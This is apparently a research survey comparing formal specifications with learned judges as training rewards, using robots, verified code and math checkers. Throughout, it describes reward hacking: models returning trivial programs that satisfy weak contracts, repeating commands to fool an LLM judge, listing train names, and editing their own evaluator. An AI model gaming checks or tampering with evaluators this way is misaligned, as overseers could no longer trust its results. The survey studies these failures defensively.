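These results weaken one of the main arguments for temporal logic, that people can read and check a formula. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers published from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors. The experiment may understate how well reviewers can do, though, because the task was new to the participants, they had only some practice questions with feedback to prepare them, and a wrong answer cost them only 67 cents. An engineer with a day to study the formula and a model checker to test it should do better.

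### Formulas translated by language models

Language models could translate English instructions into formulas so that people don't have to write them. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas, had software and language models describe them in English, and asked five models to translate the descriptions back into formulas. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69% right when it saw a few examples first. It got 48% right on instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions.

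Accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex, and some of the errors were in the English paraphrases. Human reviewers checked the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote many of them, amounting to 29% of all paraphrases in the benchmark. Their changes raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

By November 2026, newer models did better. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, compared two of them with a small translator of their own that runs on a robot's computer:

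| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested conditions on coloured regions | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The sentences about coloured regions come from Bayat and colleagues' data, so the rise from 48% to 74% suggests fast progress, although the test sets and prompts differ. The mine rover's commands, which include setting off explosives and leaving the blast zone in time, are closest to practical use. An accuracy of 97.2% still means about 17 wrong formulas in the 599 commands tested.

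The small translator builds each formula from a fixed set of options, so it cannot produce a syntax error. Software would have caught such errors anyway, and Schön and colleagues point out that a well-formed formula may still not mean what the user intended.

A synthesis tool doesn't correct a mistranslated formula either, because it builds a controller to satisfy whatever formula it is given. Bayat and colleagues ran their tool on robot instructions that Claude had translated correctly and that the tool could handle. It found a controller for 97% of them, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

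As a safeguard, their system translates the formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm the result. The researchers have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way. The capture-the-flag experiment gives reason to doubt that users catch many, since its participants tended to approve bad specifications and did no better with English text than with symbols.

Models also have to match ordinary words to the right propositions, and *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports a severe drop in accuracy when a test includes this step.

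### Learning the formula from labelled examples

A user can also arrive at a formula without writing or reading one. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a system that starts with a large set of candidate LTLf formulas and asks the user to label example runs as acceptable or not. Each label eliminates every candidate that disagrees with it. If each question split the remaining candidates in half, 20 labels would be enough to pick one formula out of a million.

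This could catch the missing "always". The system would show the user a run in which the robot starts elsewhere, visits the coffee machine and never goes to the office. The formula without G accepts this run and the formula with G rejects it, so the user could choose between them by labeling this one run.

An earlier experiment suggests that people without much training can do this. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), participants taught a robot to set a table, and the trained robots made no mistakes in testing. The learned specifications were close to the true formula but not always identical, with a median similarity of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. Correct behaviour in the tests therefore didn't prove that the formula was right, and the difference might matter with another table or other objects.

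The method also shares a weakness with learned reward models. Labels rule out only the mistakes that appear in the runs the user sees. If none of the candidate formulas includes a condition about spilled coffee, labeling more runs will not add one.

### Trivial programs that pass a perfect checker

None of this shows whether training finds the gaps in a formal specification. The closest evidence comes from program verification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each function has a contract that sets conditions on its inputs and output. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets its contract for every permitted input. These contracts relate the input and output of one function call, whereas temporal formulas describe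 events over time. But the reward came from an exact logical check, which is the property that advocates of temporal logic value most.

The model earned 1 for a program that passed the verifier and 0.1 for one that compiled without passing. It got nothing if it changed the contract or used a command that switches verification off. On 265 tasks held back from training, its average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read some of the programs and found that the model was exploiting weak contracts:

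| Task | What the contract required | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Packing cowbells into boxes | A result of at least 0 | Return 0 |
| Remaining area of a farm | The same value as a helper function supplied with the task | Call the helper function |

The cowbell program is useless, although the verifier correctly accepted it as meeting its contract. The farm program gives correct answers, so it would satisfy someone who only wanted the area, but it defeats the purpose of the exercise, which was to teach the model to work out solutions for itself. Tan also found that the model was drifting towards standard templates that compiled but proved nothing, which exploits the 0.1 bonus, not the contracts.

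Tan doesn't report how often the model did any of this. The examples come from five tasks whose outputs the software had logged throughout training. An indirect clue is that Tan later used another language model to remove tasks with unfaithful, leaky or trivial contracts, and only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source remained. But the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, and its judgements may be wrong, so the 71% it removed is not an estimate of the share of exploitable tasks.

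Training on filtered tasks from several sources produced a much lower score, which peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Weak contracts probably account for part of the difference, but the filtered tasks were also harder and the model had to answer in a new format.

### What checks can catch before training

Advocates can reply that a weak specification is easier to find and repair than a flaw in a neural network, because a formula can be tested before anyone trains on it. There are several kinds of test, which catch different faults.

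**Impossible and empty formulas.** Software can detect formulas that no run satisfies and formulas that every run satisfies, and Bayat and colleagues used such a filter to build their benchmark. The filter would not flag *coffee* → F *office*, because a run that starts at the coffee machine and never reaches the office violates that formula. The software also needs a model of the environment to detect that the robot never starts there.

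A vacuity check tests whether the "if" part of a formula, its assumption, ever comes true. It would flag the blocking strategy in the maze, where the assumption fails in every run. A designer with a model of the environment could also check in advance whether the agent can force the assumption to fail. But a coffee robot that fulfils one request and then blocks the doorway would pass a simple vacuity check, because the assumption came true once. The check also doesn't show whether the robot stopped the requests or people just didn't want coffee.

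A designer can test a specification by collecting examples of bad behaviour and checking that it rejects them. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for Dafny contracts. It runs a program, changes the output to something wrong, and tests whether the contract rejects the changed result. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, and the wrong outputs include 3, 14 and 100. If the contract requires only that the output be at least as large as every element, it rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100.

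In one case, the test exposed a weak contract in an existing dataset. The function searches a list for a name and reports whether it succeeded. The contract required only that the name be in the list whenever the function reports success, so a function that always reported failure would satisfy it vacuously. The contract rejected only two of eight wrong results.

Huang and colleagues used these tests to train language models to write contracts for existing programs. Trivial contracts, such as those that accept every output or forbid every input, received no reward. For other contracts, half of the maximum reward depended on proving that the program met the contract, or on earlier steps towards this. The other half depended on the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejected, and applied only if the proof succeeded. With a 7-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 18% to 24%, and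 the proportion of contracts that passed the verifier nearly doubled, to 10.4%.

The tests were not safe to use as a reward on their own. In an experiment with a smaller model, the researchers removed the reward for passing the verifier. The model's contracts then rejected 29% of wrong outputs, compared with 22% under the full reward, but fewer of its answers passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning began.

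The penalty for trivial contracts catches only blatant cases, and "a result of at least 0" might well pass. The wrong outputs catch subtler weaknesses, but the method assumes that whatever the program does is correct. If the program is wrong, a contract with a perfect score precisely describes the wrong behaviour. A designer writing a reward for a robot has no finished program to compare with, and would have to think of the bad runs themselves.

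*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents a system for finding coding tasks whose written description and tests can't both be satisfied. One language-model agent turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another formalises the tests. The system then tries to prove that no program can satisfy both, using Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers planted contradictions in tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and compared the system with a language model that judged the tasks without a proof. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

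| Result | SpecGuard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Planted conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Planted conflict proved | 51.1% | 0% |
| Planted conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on a sound task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. But when SpecGuard missed a conflict, it usually withheld a verdict instead of declaring the task sound, and anyone can recheck its proofs. It identified nine of 22 real conflicts from software projects and proved eight of those nine.

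A proof shows only that the two formalisations contradict each other, not that they faithfully represent the description and the tests. The researchers audited 60 proofs by hand and judged 52 to be faithful. The method also can't detect a specification that is merely too weak. In the maze, taking turns satisfies both the formula and the designer's wishes, so there is no contradiction to prove, even though the blocking strategy also satisfies the formula.

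## Whether the agent can fool the detectors behind the propositions

A formula can express exactly what its author meant and still depend on a faulty labelling function. Outside a simulator, that function is usually a trained classifier. If the conditions concern a language model's work, another language model may be needed to judge whether they hold. An agent can then earn reward by finding inputs that the learned detector gets wrong.

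### A corner that looks like a coffee machine

Suppose the coffee robot relies on a camera, and a reflection in one corner of the office makes the detector falsely report *coffee* in 5% of visits. One false report moves the reward machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and no later event in the errand moves it back. The robot can then go to the office empty-handed and earn the full reward of 1.

If the errors on different visits are independent, the chance of at least one false report in $k$ visits is $1 - 0.95^k$:

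| Visits to the corner | Chance of a false report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 60 | 95% |

Now suppose the real coffee machine stands among plants, and the robot steps on a plant in 10% of its attempts. Fetching real coffee earns 0.9 on average. If the deadline leaves time for 60 visits to the corner and the walk to the office, waiting for a false report earns 0.95, so training favours a robot that never fetches coffee. The policy takes the reward machine's state as an input, so the robot can learn to wait in the corner during $u_0$ and leave when the state changes to $u_1$.

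Discounting makes waiting less attractive but doesn't rule it out. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and one visit per step, waiting multiplies the value of the reward by

$$\frac{0.05}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.34$$

A delay of about ten steps has the same effect. So even a robot that never touches a plant does better by choosing the corner if the real errand takes at least 11 steps longer.

The same detector would do very well in an ordinary test. A robot wandering at random over the 108 squares is in the corner about once every 108 steps, so it triggers a false report roughly once every 2,160 steps, or about a 3% chance in a 60-step run. These errors add about the same small amount to the score of every policy that ignores the corner, so they don't change how those policies rank. During training, however, a false success reinforces the visits to the corner that led to it, and those visits produce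 more false successes. Overoptimisation of a whole reward model works the same way.

The calculation changes if the errors are correlated. If the reflection depends on how somebody set the blinds that morning, for example, all 60 visits produce the same reading, so the chance of a false report stays at 5% and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

### Noisy labels with a true reward

An agent can gain from a false label only if that label affects its reward. Engineers can prevent this by calculating the reward from true labels during training and using the detector only to estimate the reward machine's state. The trained agent can then work without the true labels. A false *coffee* label may still mislead the robot about its progress, but it doesn't increase the robot's reward.

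*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied this arrangement with a mining robot on a small grid. The robot has to dig up gold, which lies in four of the squares, and take it to a depot. It earns 1 for delivering gold and loses 0.05 for each move, and visiting the depot ends the episode. The robot has only an estimate of the probability that digging in each square yields gold, because it cannot tell gold from other minerals. The researchers tested two kinds of error in these estimates, one spread fairly evenly across the squares and the other a false positive on a single worthless square, and varied the size of each.

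They compared several ways of using these estimates. One treated a square as gold if its estimated probability of being gold was at least 50%. This worked well while the errors were small, but failed once an error put any square on the wrong side of the threshold. Another kept a running probability that the robot had gold, and treated every dig as an independent chance of finding it, even in a square already dug. This did poorly overall, and the robot usually dug in the same square repeatedly.

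Digging in the same square repeatedly is pointless because the square either contains gold or doesn't. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how repeated digs can still inflate the estimated chance of success. If a square has an estimated 0.3 chance of gold and each dig is treated as independent, the running probability of having found gold after $k$ digs is $1 - 0.7^k$. Five digs raise it to 83%, although the correct figure is still 30%. When the researchers counted only the first dig in each square, the robot handled the errors much better.

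The 2022 paper describes the repeated digging as exploiting errors, but the extra digs earned no reward, so it wasn't specification gaming. In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues prove that when the reward comes from true labels, the choice of detector doesn't affect which behaviour is optimal. A bad detector only makes that behaviour harder to learn.

The 2024 experiments include two more failures of this kind. In one environment, an agent drives through an intersection to collect a package and then returns home, and it receives a delayed penalty if it crosses on red. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. The light is red less than half the time, so a detector that picks the more likely answer always records that a reversing agent did not run a red light. Agents using this detector often reversed through the intersection, even on red.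 They would have been gaming the reward if the detector had also decided the penalty.

In the other environment, a robot has to enter a kitchen and make sure three chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see this from outside. If it treats every step outside as a new chance that each chore is done, then after ten steps it calculates a 95% probability that all three are done. The correct figure is 1 in 27, or about 4%. Agents that made this mistake wandered outside and never did the chores.

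The best method trained a network to predict the reward machine's state from the whole history, so it could learn which errors were linked. An agent using this method did about as well as one with perfect labels in all four environments tested. But the method needs training data labelled with the machine's true state, which may be hard to collect for rare events.

The researchers also tried GPT-4o as a detector in the driving environment, where it did nearly as well as a classifier trained for the task. But they tested it on runs from a random policy, and the faulty coffee detector would also pass such a test.

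### When the detector decides the reward

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues first trained a classifier on a fixed set of labelled runs. A reward machine then calculated the agent's reward entirely from the classifier's output, so the agent never received a true label or a true reward. The researchers evaluated the finished policies with the true labels, so an agent that had learned to fool the classifier would have scored badly.

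One environment was an 8-by-8 grid with six coloured shapes, and the classifier learned from 5,000 random runs. The other was a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, where the classifier learned from 350 runs that the researchers controlled by hand.

| Task | True score | Best possible or best known |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit three triangles in order | 1.00 | 1 |
| Grid: visit all six shapes, ordered by colour | 0.94 | 1 |
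| Grid: visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | 1 |
| Arm: find the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 1 |

On every task, training on the classifier's reward also improved the true score. This is the most direct evidence that a formula can still reward the intended behaviour when the agent is optimised against a learned detector. But the test was fairly easy, at least on the grid, where the classifier was almost perfect. A classifier working from camera images of a cluttered office would probably make more errors for the agent to exploit.

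The same study trained a network to predict each task's reward directly, without a reward machine. With the robot arm, agents trained on this network earned high predicted rewards but almost no true reward. One task was to pick up all three boxes in order, which no run in the training data did. The network had to predict the reward for a success that was missing from its data, while the classifier only had to recognise each box being lifted.

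This supports the idea that a narrow detector is safer than a model that scores the whole task. But the network learned from a small, fixed set of rewards calculated from labels, not from human comparisons, and nobody corrected it during training. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that wrong labels can still lead to harmful behaviour and that an attacker could create inputs that change them.

### Learning the reward machine from noisy sensors

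Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, used the office grid with its coffee errand and two longer errands. Their agents had to learn the reward machine as well as the policy. Both the reward for updating the policy and the shaping rewards came from the machine's estimated state, so they depended on noisy labels. The system also had the true outcome of each episode, which it used to decide when to replace the reward machine.

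The experiments varied the probability that a sensor reading is correct, using 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. When only the sensors for the first part of an errand were noisy, agents often did about as well as agents with a handcrafted reward machine. The exceptions were one longer errand at 0.5 and the other at 0.8 and 0.5. When the coffee, office and plant sensors were all noisy, the experiments at 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours. The practical limit was about 0.75, where agents still performed well but took longer to train.

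These noise levels are less severe than they sound. Suppose that one square in 108 has a coffee machine and that the sensor is equally accurate on squares with and without one. If half of its *coffee* reports are wrong, it still raises a false alarm on less than 1% of visits to other squares. The sensor was also equally unreliable everywhere, so the agent had no reason to seek out a particular square for its errors. The experiment shows that agents can learn from a reward with random errors, but it doesn't test whether they would exploit an error that occurs in one place.

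Potential-based shaping still prevents an agent from accumulating reward by repeating a loop, but the agent can keep some unearned reward if the estimate of its progress is wrong when the episode ends.

In 2026, Parac and colleagues extended the method to continuous environments and neural network policies. Across a range of noise levels, their agents did about as well as agents with handcrafted reward machines and better than a recurrent network that tracked the history without a reward machine. The guiding rewards still come from the estimated state, so noisy labels affect part of the reward.

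### Formal conditions judged by a language model

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) used a language model to decide whether some of the propositions were true. They trained other language models to repair software and carry out tasks in a computer terminal. The model being trained first writes a plan in stages. Another model translates the plan into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and specifies what each stage must achieve. Ordinary programs check the conditions that have an exact test, and a language model judges the rest. These conditions apply to the start and end of each stage. They are not temporal-logic formulas, but they depend on labels in the same way.

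A run earns 1 if its result passes the task's tests and −1 if it fails. Each stage adds or subtracts a smaller amount, depending on whether it met its conditions. Wang and colleagues anticipated that a model might satisfy the judge through ritual behaviour, such as running the same test command several times when a condition requires repeated attempts to fix a problem and retry.

They therefore added penalties that a program applies without consulting the judge. The rules cover:

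- running the same command three times in a row;
- commands that do nothing or only wait;
- commands and scripts that only print fixed text;
- steps without any action, except the last;
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed.

As the researchers had anticipated, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for 30 steps without the penalties learned to print text and repeat commands that had no effect on the task. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% from before training. The trained model solved 49.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software problems, compared with 44.0% before training and 56.0% when training included the penalties. It was therefore getting better at the task while gaming the judge.

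With the penalties in place, the researchers saw almost none of this behaviour. But they were looking for the patterns their rules cover, so a new ritual could have gone unpenalised and uncounted.

The reward formula also leaves a gap. The stage rewards apply only when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail or at least 75% succeed. Each step then earns:

| Result of the run | Judge's verdict on the stage | Ordinary step | Penalised step |
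|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Conditions met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Passed | Conditions not met | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed | Conditions met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failed | Conditions not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

In a successful run, the penalty on a step is always larger than the reward the judge's approval can add. Suppose that in a failed run, repeating a command persuades the judge. The repeated step then receives −1 instead of −1.2, and the stage's ordinary steps receive −0.8, so repeating the command still increases the reward. The amounts are small, but the training algorithm rescales rewards by how much they vary between attempts. When every attempt fails, only the judge's verdicts and the penalties vary, so they determine what the model learns. This is a calculation from the formula, and the penalties seem to have worked well enough in practice.

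To measure how often the labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5.1 audit 1,200 training runs, and they checked a sample of its judgements by hand. The audit found errors in 8.0% of the conditions assigned to stages and in 4.8% of the 5,912 verdicts on whether a stage had succeeded. The most common cause of a wrong verdict was a run too long for the judge to read in full.

A run had about five stages on average, so if the errors were independent, more than a fifth of runs would contain at least one wrong verdict. An average error rate doesn't show whether a model can cause errors deliberately or learn to cause them more often, just as the coffee detector's average doesn't show how it performs in the corner. In the training run without penalties, however, the model did learn to produce behaviour that the judge wrongly accepted.

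## Comparisons between formal checks and learned judges

A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same task, one with a temporal-logic reward and the other with a reward model fitted to human preferences, then score both on a measure of the intended behavior that neither reward used. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. A few studies of robots and cars come close. Language models trained on checkable answers provide evidence on a much larger scale, although the checks used in that training are simpler than temporal logic.

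### The nearest experiments on robots and cars

The closest comparison is in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, where Li and colleagues tested a reward machine with a learned classifier against a network that predicted each task's reward directly. The network had one advantage because it trained on the same tasks it would later score, while the classifier learned only to recognise things like colours, shapes and open drawers.

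The reward machine still did far better. In a task that gave a reward of 1 for each circuit of three triangles, its agents averaged 5.36 circuits, and the network's agents completed none. In a task that required holding up a red box for as long as possible, the reward machine's agents had a true score of 1,538, and the network's agents scored 0.

A score of 0 doesn't prove gaming, though. Agents with a reward machine also scored 0 on every robot-arm task when the researchers removed the shaping rewards, because random movement almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box. The learning curves show gaming only with the arm, where the network's agents earned high predicted rewards for achieving nothing. On the grid, the network predicted almost no reward for most runs, so its agents had little to learn from.

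In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) used human preferences but did not train an agent. They note that drivers sometimes prefer an illegal rolling stop to a full one, so their method fixes the traffic rule as a formula in signal temporal logic and uses people's choices only to set the weights on its parts. Each weight is positive and multiplies a margin before the robustness degree takes the minimum or maximum.

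Suppose run A of the coffee robot has a margin of 0.3 for avoiding plants and 0.6 for reaching the office, while run B has margins of 0.5 and 0.4. The ordinary minimum ranks B higher, by 0.4 to 0.3. Halving the office margin reverses the order, with 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so a designer can use weights to favour runs that get further into the office. But a run that hits a plant has a negative margin, and no positive weight can make it positive, so that run will always rank below A and B.

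Eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated approaches to a stop sign and 50 pairs of approaches to a pedestrian crossing. Every approach was legal. The researchers fitted their weighted formula, a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to these choices. They used one participant's choices to test whether each method would rank a legal stop above an illegal one.

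| Measure | Weighted formula | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted, stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| New choices predicted, crossing | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Legal stop preferred, after training on legal stops only | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Legal stop preferred, after adding 50 legal–illegal pairs | 100% | 87% | 100% |

All three methods predicted people's choices about equally well, so using a formula made little difference to accuracy. After training on legal stops, the Bradley–Terry model scored the illegal stop higher in most test pairs, so an agent trained on its scores could well have learned to run the stop sign. Adding fifty comparisons removed most of the problem.

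The formula's 100% is true by construction, because the same formula defined which stops were legal. The Bradley–Terry model was a weighted sum of six features, much simpler than a modern reward model. The guarantee is a drawback when a user has a good reason to break the rule, such as making way for an ambulance, because no choice of weights can express that. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) later replaced the random search for weights with an exact optimisation and applied the method to robot navigation and Formula 1 data.

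Agents don't always game a preference model. *PEBBLE* (2021) trained simulated robots to walk and run using 1,400 pieces of feedback, and they did as well as robots trained on the environment's true reward. The method also matched the true reward on six manipulation tasks. That reward wasn't a temporal-logic formula, so the results show that preferences can be good enough for such tasks, but not how a formula would have compared.

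Formal checks can also replace annotators. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) had a language model write step-by-step driving instructions, which software turned into small automata. A model checker tested each automaton against a list of LTL specifications, and the response that satisfied more of them counted as preferred. Training on these comparisons raised the share of specifications satisfied from 60% to above 90%.

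The training rewarded that same share, so measuring it would not reveal a requirement missing from the list. Counting specifications also gives them equal weight, so a controller that breaks only the rule against hitting pedestrians would rank above one that breaks two minor rules.

### Language models trained on checkable answers

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a known correct answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails.

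Most of these programs check an end product, whereas a temporal formula checks a sequence of events. An answer check gives the same reward for a valid derivation, a lucky guess and a calculation in which two mistakes cancel out. These experiments therefore show how well an exact check withstands heavy optimisation, but they don't test temporal operators. The exploits of the robustness degree can't occur in them either, because a pass-or-fail reward has no margin to inflate.

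According to Wang and Xiong (2025) in *AUTORULE*, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for accuracy and format instead of neural reward models in its reasoning model R1, to reduce reward hacking. One reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the required format, and another was for putting the reasoning between designated markers.

Baldo and colleagues observed in 2026 that such rewards allow much longer optimisation, but they relied on developers' experience for this and measured only preference models. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since counselling and fiction may be harder to improve than mathematics for reasons unrelated to the type of reward. Mathematics allows a fairer comparison, because a rule-based program and a language model can grade the same answers.

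### Right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared formal checks with learned judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to label each one right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000. They then tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model.

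More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. They can fail to recognise that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes", or that 0.5π equals 90°. The checkers also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

The researchers then added a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck every answer that the rules rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using either the rules alone or the rules plus this learned judge as the reward. Adding the judge raised the trained model's best average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%.

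Next, they trained the judge to grade more accurately. It now recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and its approvals were more reliable. But the model trained with this better judge reached only 55.6%, because it learned to game the judge. The judge's rewards kept rising, while GPT-4o's grades of the same answers did not keep pace. As with the counselling reward model, accuracy on a fixed test did not show how easily a policy could game the judge.

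In a separate test, Huang and colleagues tried to fool judges with empty characters and garbled text. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before deciding were easy to fool, while those that gave a direct verdict were much more robust. A policy trained against one of the direct-verdict judges showed no reward hacking. The design of a learned judge can therefore matter as much as the choice between a judge and a rule.

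*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concluded that whether a checker accepts too much or rejects too much depends on what it tests and who built it. The usual contrast, in which rules reject too much and learned judges accept too much, therefore has exceptions. Unit tests are exact programs, but they often accept faulty code because they cover too few cases. One learned reward model in the review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

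### When a rare error does more damage than a common one

The harm from random errors is easy to calculate. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The average benefit of being right is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Common training methods compare responses to the same question with one another, so only this difference affects what the model learns. Random errors slow learning by the factor $J$ as long as it stays above 0. Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two checkers on a standard set of mathematics problems called MATH-500:

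| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

If the errors were random, the language model would provide a signal a little over half as strong as the rules. Models can learn from much weaker signals. In an experiment described in the review, Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, so $J$ was 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But a different model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

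An error that the model can trigger deliberately is far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When they made a trigger work only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because it gave too little advantage over answering properly. The faulty coffee detector was exploitable because its error could also be triggered deliberately.

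Policies have found such triggers in real language-model judges. In one experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's review, 94% of responses became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to submit nothing.

Rule-based checkers also have triggers, but the ones in the review seem harder to exploit. One checker accepted whole-number answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, but a model would still have to do nearly all the work to get that close. Training on incomplete unit tests raised one model's reward by 8.37 points. Only 0.20 points of that gain carried over to new problems, but the model's accuracy on those problems did not fall.

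An exact checker does not protect against reward tampering, in which the model alters the checker itself. Wu and colleagues gave a small model access to its own evaluator, and it ended up cheating in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems.

### Naming the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., April 2026) showed that models also game exact checks without tampering. Each of its puzzles describes several trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A program then applies the rule to the trains and checks whether it predicts every label correctly.

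The program makes no errors, but it doesn't check the whole task. A model can pass by listing the answers, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound", without finding any pattern. Some responses made the list look like a rule by stating that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several named cars.

To detect shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and tested the same response again. "Has a red car" remains correct after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the second one.

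GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Olmo 3, all trained on verifiable rewards, took shortcuts, while the models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took none. Across all models, the researchers found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest.

These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the researchers also trained two models that differed only in the checker. With the original check, a gap between the reward and the score under the new names opened partway through training and kept widening. Gupta and Joshi report that it had reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

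This is similar to how a temporal formula fails when its author leaves out a requirement, much as Tan's model returned 0 because the contract allowed it. The repair took little effort and needed no new human judgements, but the researchers first had to recognise the shortcut. Renaming also wouldn't catch every trick. A model could describe each eastbound train separately by its colours and lengths, and this list would still work after the names changed. Preventing that would require another rule, perhaps a limit on the answer's length.

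### An exact check of the wrong property

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) compared several checks on a task where the true score could be calculated. In the task, a language model has to explain an access policy's decision by citing the features responsible for it. An access policy is a program that allows or blocks requests. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, with 124,416 possible combinations.

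Because the policy is a program, the researchers could find every smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Sufficiency, one of the simpler checks, tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features are enough, and the model cites those three and five others. It gets full marks for sufficiency, but its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true score, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 0.55.

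The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each check. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Check used as the reward | Features cited, early and late in training | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 5.3 → 3.9; 4.0 → 3.8 | 0.838; 0.905 |
| Exact formula, with a language model reading the explanation | 5.3 → 4.2 | 0.865 |
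| Sufficiency | 6.0 → 7.5; 5.1 → 8.6 | 0.667; 0.639 |
| Recall only | 6.1 → 7.4 | 0.692 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 6.2 → 4.6 | 0.714 |

The model gamed the sufficiency and recall checks by citing more features. In one run, the sufficiency check's score reached 0.940 on new examples while the true score was 0.667. Both checks are exact programs, but neither measures precision, so citing extra features carries no penalty. The check on the stated decision failed because nearly every response stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all the responses earned the same reward and the model learned nothing.

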